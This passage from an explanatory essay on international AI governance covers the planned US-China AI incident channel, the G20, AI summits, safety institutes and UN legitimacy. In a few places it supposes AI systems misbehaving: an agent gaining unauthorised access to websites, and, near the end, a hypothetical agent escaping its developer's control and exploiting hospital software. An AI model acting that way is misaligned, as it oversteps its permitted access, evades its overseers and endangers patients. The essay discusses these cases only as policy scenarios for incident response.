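Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents after President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article, quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI.

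Neither of the quoted passages defines an incident, and specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's criterion but not Chan's. The Australian breach might have met neither, because it happened in a third country.

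Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise the officials at each end of the channel would have nothing to pass on. California already requires such reports, but they go to a state emergency office, so the right person in Washington may not hear in time.

By November the two governments had made some progress. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were setting up the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep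 humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Once it works, the channel could be faster than any meeting, because one official only has to call another. But the other official may not take the call. China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The AI channel also depends on relations between the two countries, which are strained. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

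### The G20

The G20 has moved quickly in past crises. Its leaders held their first summit in November 2008, 60 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. In March 2020 they met by video 56 days after WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19, more than eight months before the General Assembly's special session. The United States, China, India, Japan and Brazil are all members, so a G20 call on AI could include most of the governments with direct influence over the industry.

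The G20's members decide by consensus, so the American objection to global governance would apply there too. The group has no permanent staff to investigate an incident, and most countries have no seat of their own, though the European Union and the African Union represent many of them. Even members may not be invited to a summit. Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Miami.

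Britain can use its presidency to prepare an AI agreement in meetings of officials and ministers throughout 2027. It could also propose an emergency video call if an incident happened before the Manchester summit, though the leaders would have to agree to join.

### The AI summits and the safety institutes

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where both the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Later hosts broadened the subject, and at the Paris summit in February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Company executives attend, and a host can obtain promises from them that the UN cannot require. But each host chooses the agenda, and a summit held about once a year cannot do much about an incident in the week it happens.

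Specialists can work faster than leaders. AI safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have since run joint tests to find out why laboratories get different results from the same model. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, and the United States remains a member although it opposes global governance. Miliband told the Council that Britain's institute works "hand in glove" with the Americans and the leading laboratories.

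After an incident, the institutes could compare records and agree on a technical description while ministers were still arranging a call. They cannot give companies orders, and China is outside the network. Still, Chinese specialists take part in wider discussions. Axios (2025) listed China's AI safety institute among the bodies represented at talks around the General Assembly in September 2025.

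### If Washington does not want the meeting

Of the two countries with the most frontier AI developers, China publicly supports a UN role, and the United States accepts dialogue but objects to binding rules and global oversight. The common objection that the UN cannot achieve anything on AI if these countries oppose it therefore overstates their opposition, especially China's. However, binding rules and global oversight would also do the most to change how American companies behave.

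Pressure from other governments has not changed Washington's position so far. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that Trump's approach contrasted even with Xi's. Isolation does the United States little harm while other countries still want American models. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations with China allowed. A UN meeting is unlikely to win larger concessions from the two governments than they would make in direct talks.

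Countries can still agree on rules without the largest powers. The United States, China and Russia never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but most countries did, and the legal trade in mines almost disappeared. The ban has since weakened. Finland, one of the two countries behind the Call for Control, withdrew in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia, which had never given up its mines. Members of an AI agreement without the United States might similarly abandon it once they saw others gaining an advantage.

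Importing countries have more influence over AI than they had over Russian mines, because developers want to sell to them. A group of governments could agree to buy only models that independent evaluators had tested, and a UN meeting would be a convenient place to recruit more members. They could also appoint contact officials and train incident teams without American permission. None of these steps would give inspectors access to a laboratory in California or stop a company from releasing a model in its own country.

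Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, thinks governments should act without waiting for coordination. In Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, he urges every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and bar unsafe companies from its market. Small countries would have to act together, because each has too few customers to put much pressure on a company alone.

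### Legitimacy and delay

Critics of universal membership can point to slow procedures. According to a Stimson Center commentary on the Council's 2025 debate, many UN processes date from "an era of telegrams". Smaller groups can be quick. Finland and Norway gathered leaders online 37 days after launching their Call, while the General Assembly took more than five months to appoint the members of its Scientific Panel.

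The UN's large membership explains only part of the delay. The General Assembly's emergency session on Ukraine was open to every member state, yet it began within three days of Russia's veto. The Assembly slows down mainly when sponsors want consensus, which the G20 always needs despite having far fewer members.

Whether wide membership is worth the extra time depends on what states want to control. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which only a few countries have, so a small group that included the United States and China could supervise most frontier training. But anyone with suitable hardware can run a model that its developer has published for download. Rules on the use of such models would need support almost everywhere, because an operator could avoid the rules in 32 countries by renting a server in another.

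The two sides also understand legitimacy differently. For Kratsios, it comes from voters, who can remove a legislature that regulates badly. Wagner objects that the people of Congo have no vote over American or Chinese developers whose systems may affect them. Universal membership would give their government a say, but it would also give one to unelected governments. A UN decision would therefore include people whom an American law leaves out, though it would not necessarily be more democratic.

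### From a bilateral alarm to a UN meeting

The channel and the UN could do different jobs in the same emergency. The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance developing among like-minded states, between Washington and Beijing, and in UN bodies open to all states, where the other two efforts might eventually come together.

UN diplomacy has worked alongside private talks between rival powers before. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev exchanged private letters while the Security Council debated in public. U Thant, the acting Secretary-General, appealed to both leaders for a pause, which they could consider without appearing to give in to each other. The settlement came through their private contacts, but the UN helped give them time to reach it.

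Superpower agreements have also become wider treaties. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons then won stronger promises on disarmament and access to peaceful nuclear technology. The General Assembly endorsed the revised treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. A US-China definition of a serious AI incident could become a wider agreement in a similar way, and developing countries would probably ask for access to AI in return for their support.

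Secrecy is the main obstacle to using the channel to warn all states. A company may fear revealing how its model works, and a government may fear showing a rival where its networks are weak. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. If Beijing passed a warning to Washington and a speech in the Security Council then made it public, Beijing might withhold the next one.

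A short public notice could avoid much of this risk. Suppose a Chinese developer lost control of an agent that was exploiting a flaw in hospital software used around the world. China could tell the United States which model was involved and how it had escaped. Other countries would need only the name of the software, the signs of an attack and the available fix. The two governments could send those details to a contact official in every country, and hospitals in Kenya could start protecting themselves the same day, before anyone called a meeting.

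If the attack continued, the United States, China or any country whose hospitals had failed could ask for a Security Council meeting. Because two rivals would already have confirmed the incident, the Council's members could spend less time arguing about whether it had happened. The September announcement committed Washington and Beijing only to a channel between themselves, so they would have to agree separately to notify anyone else.
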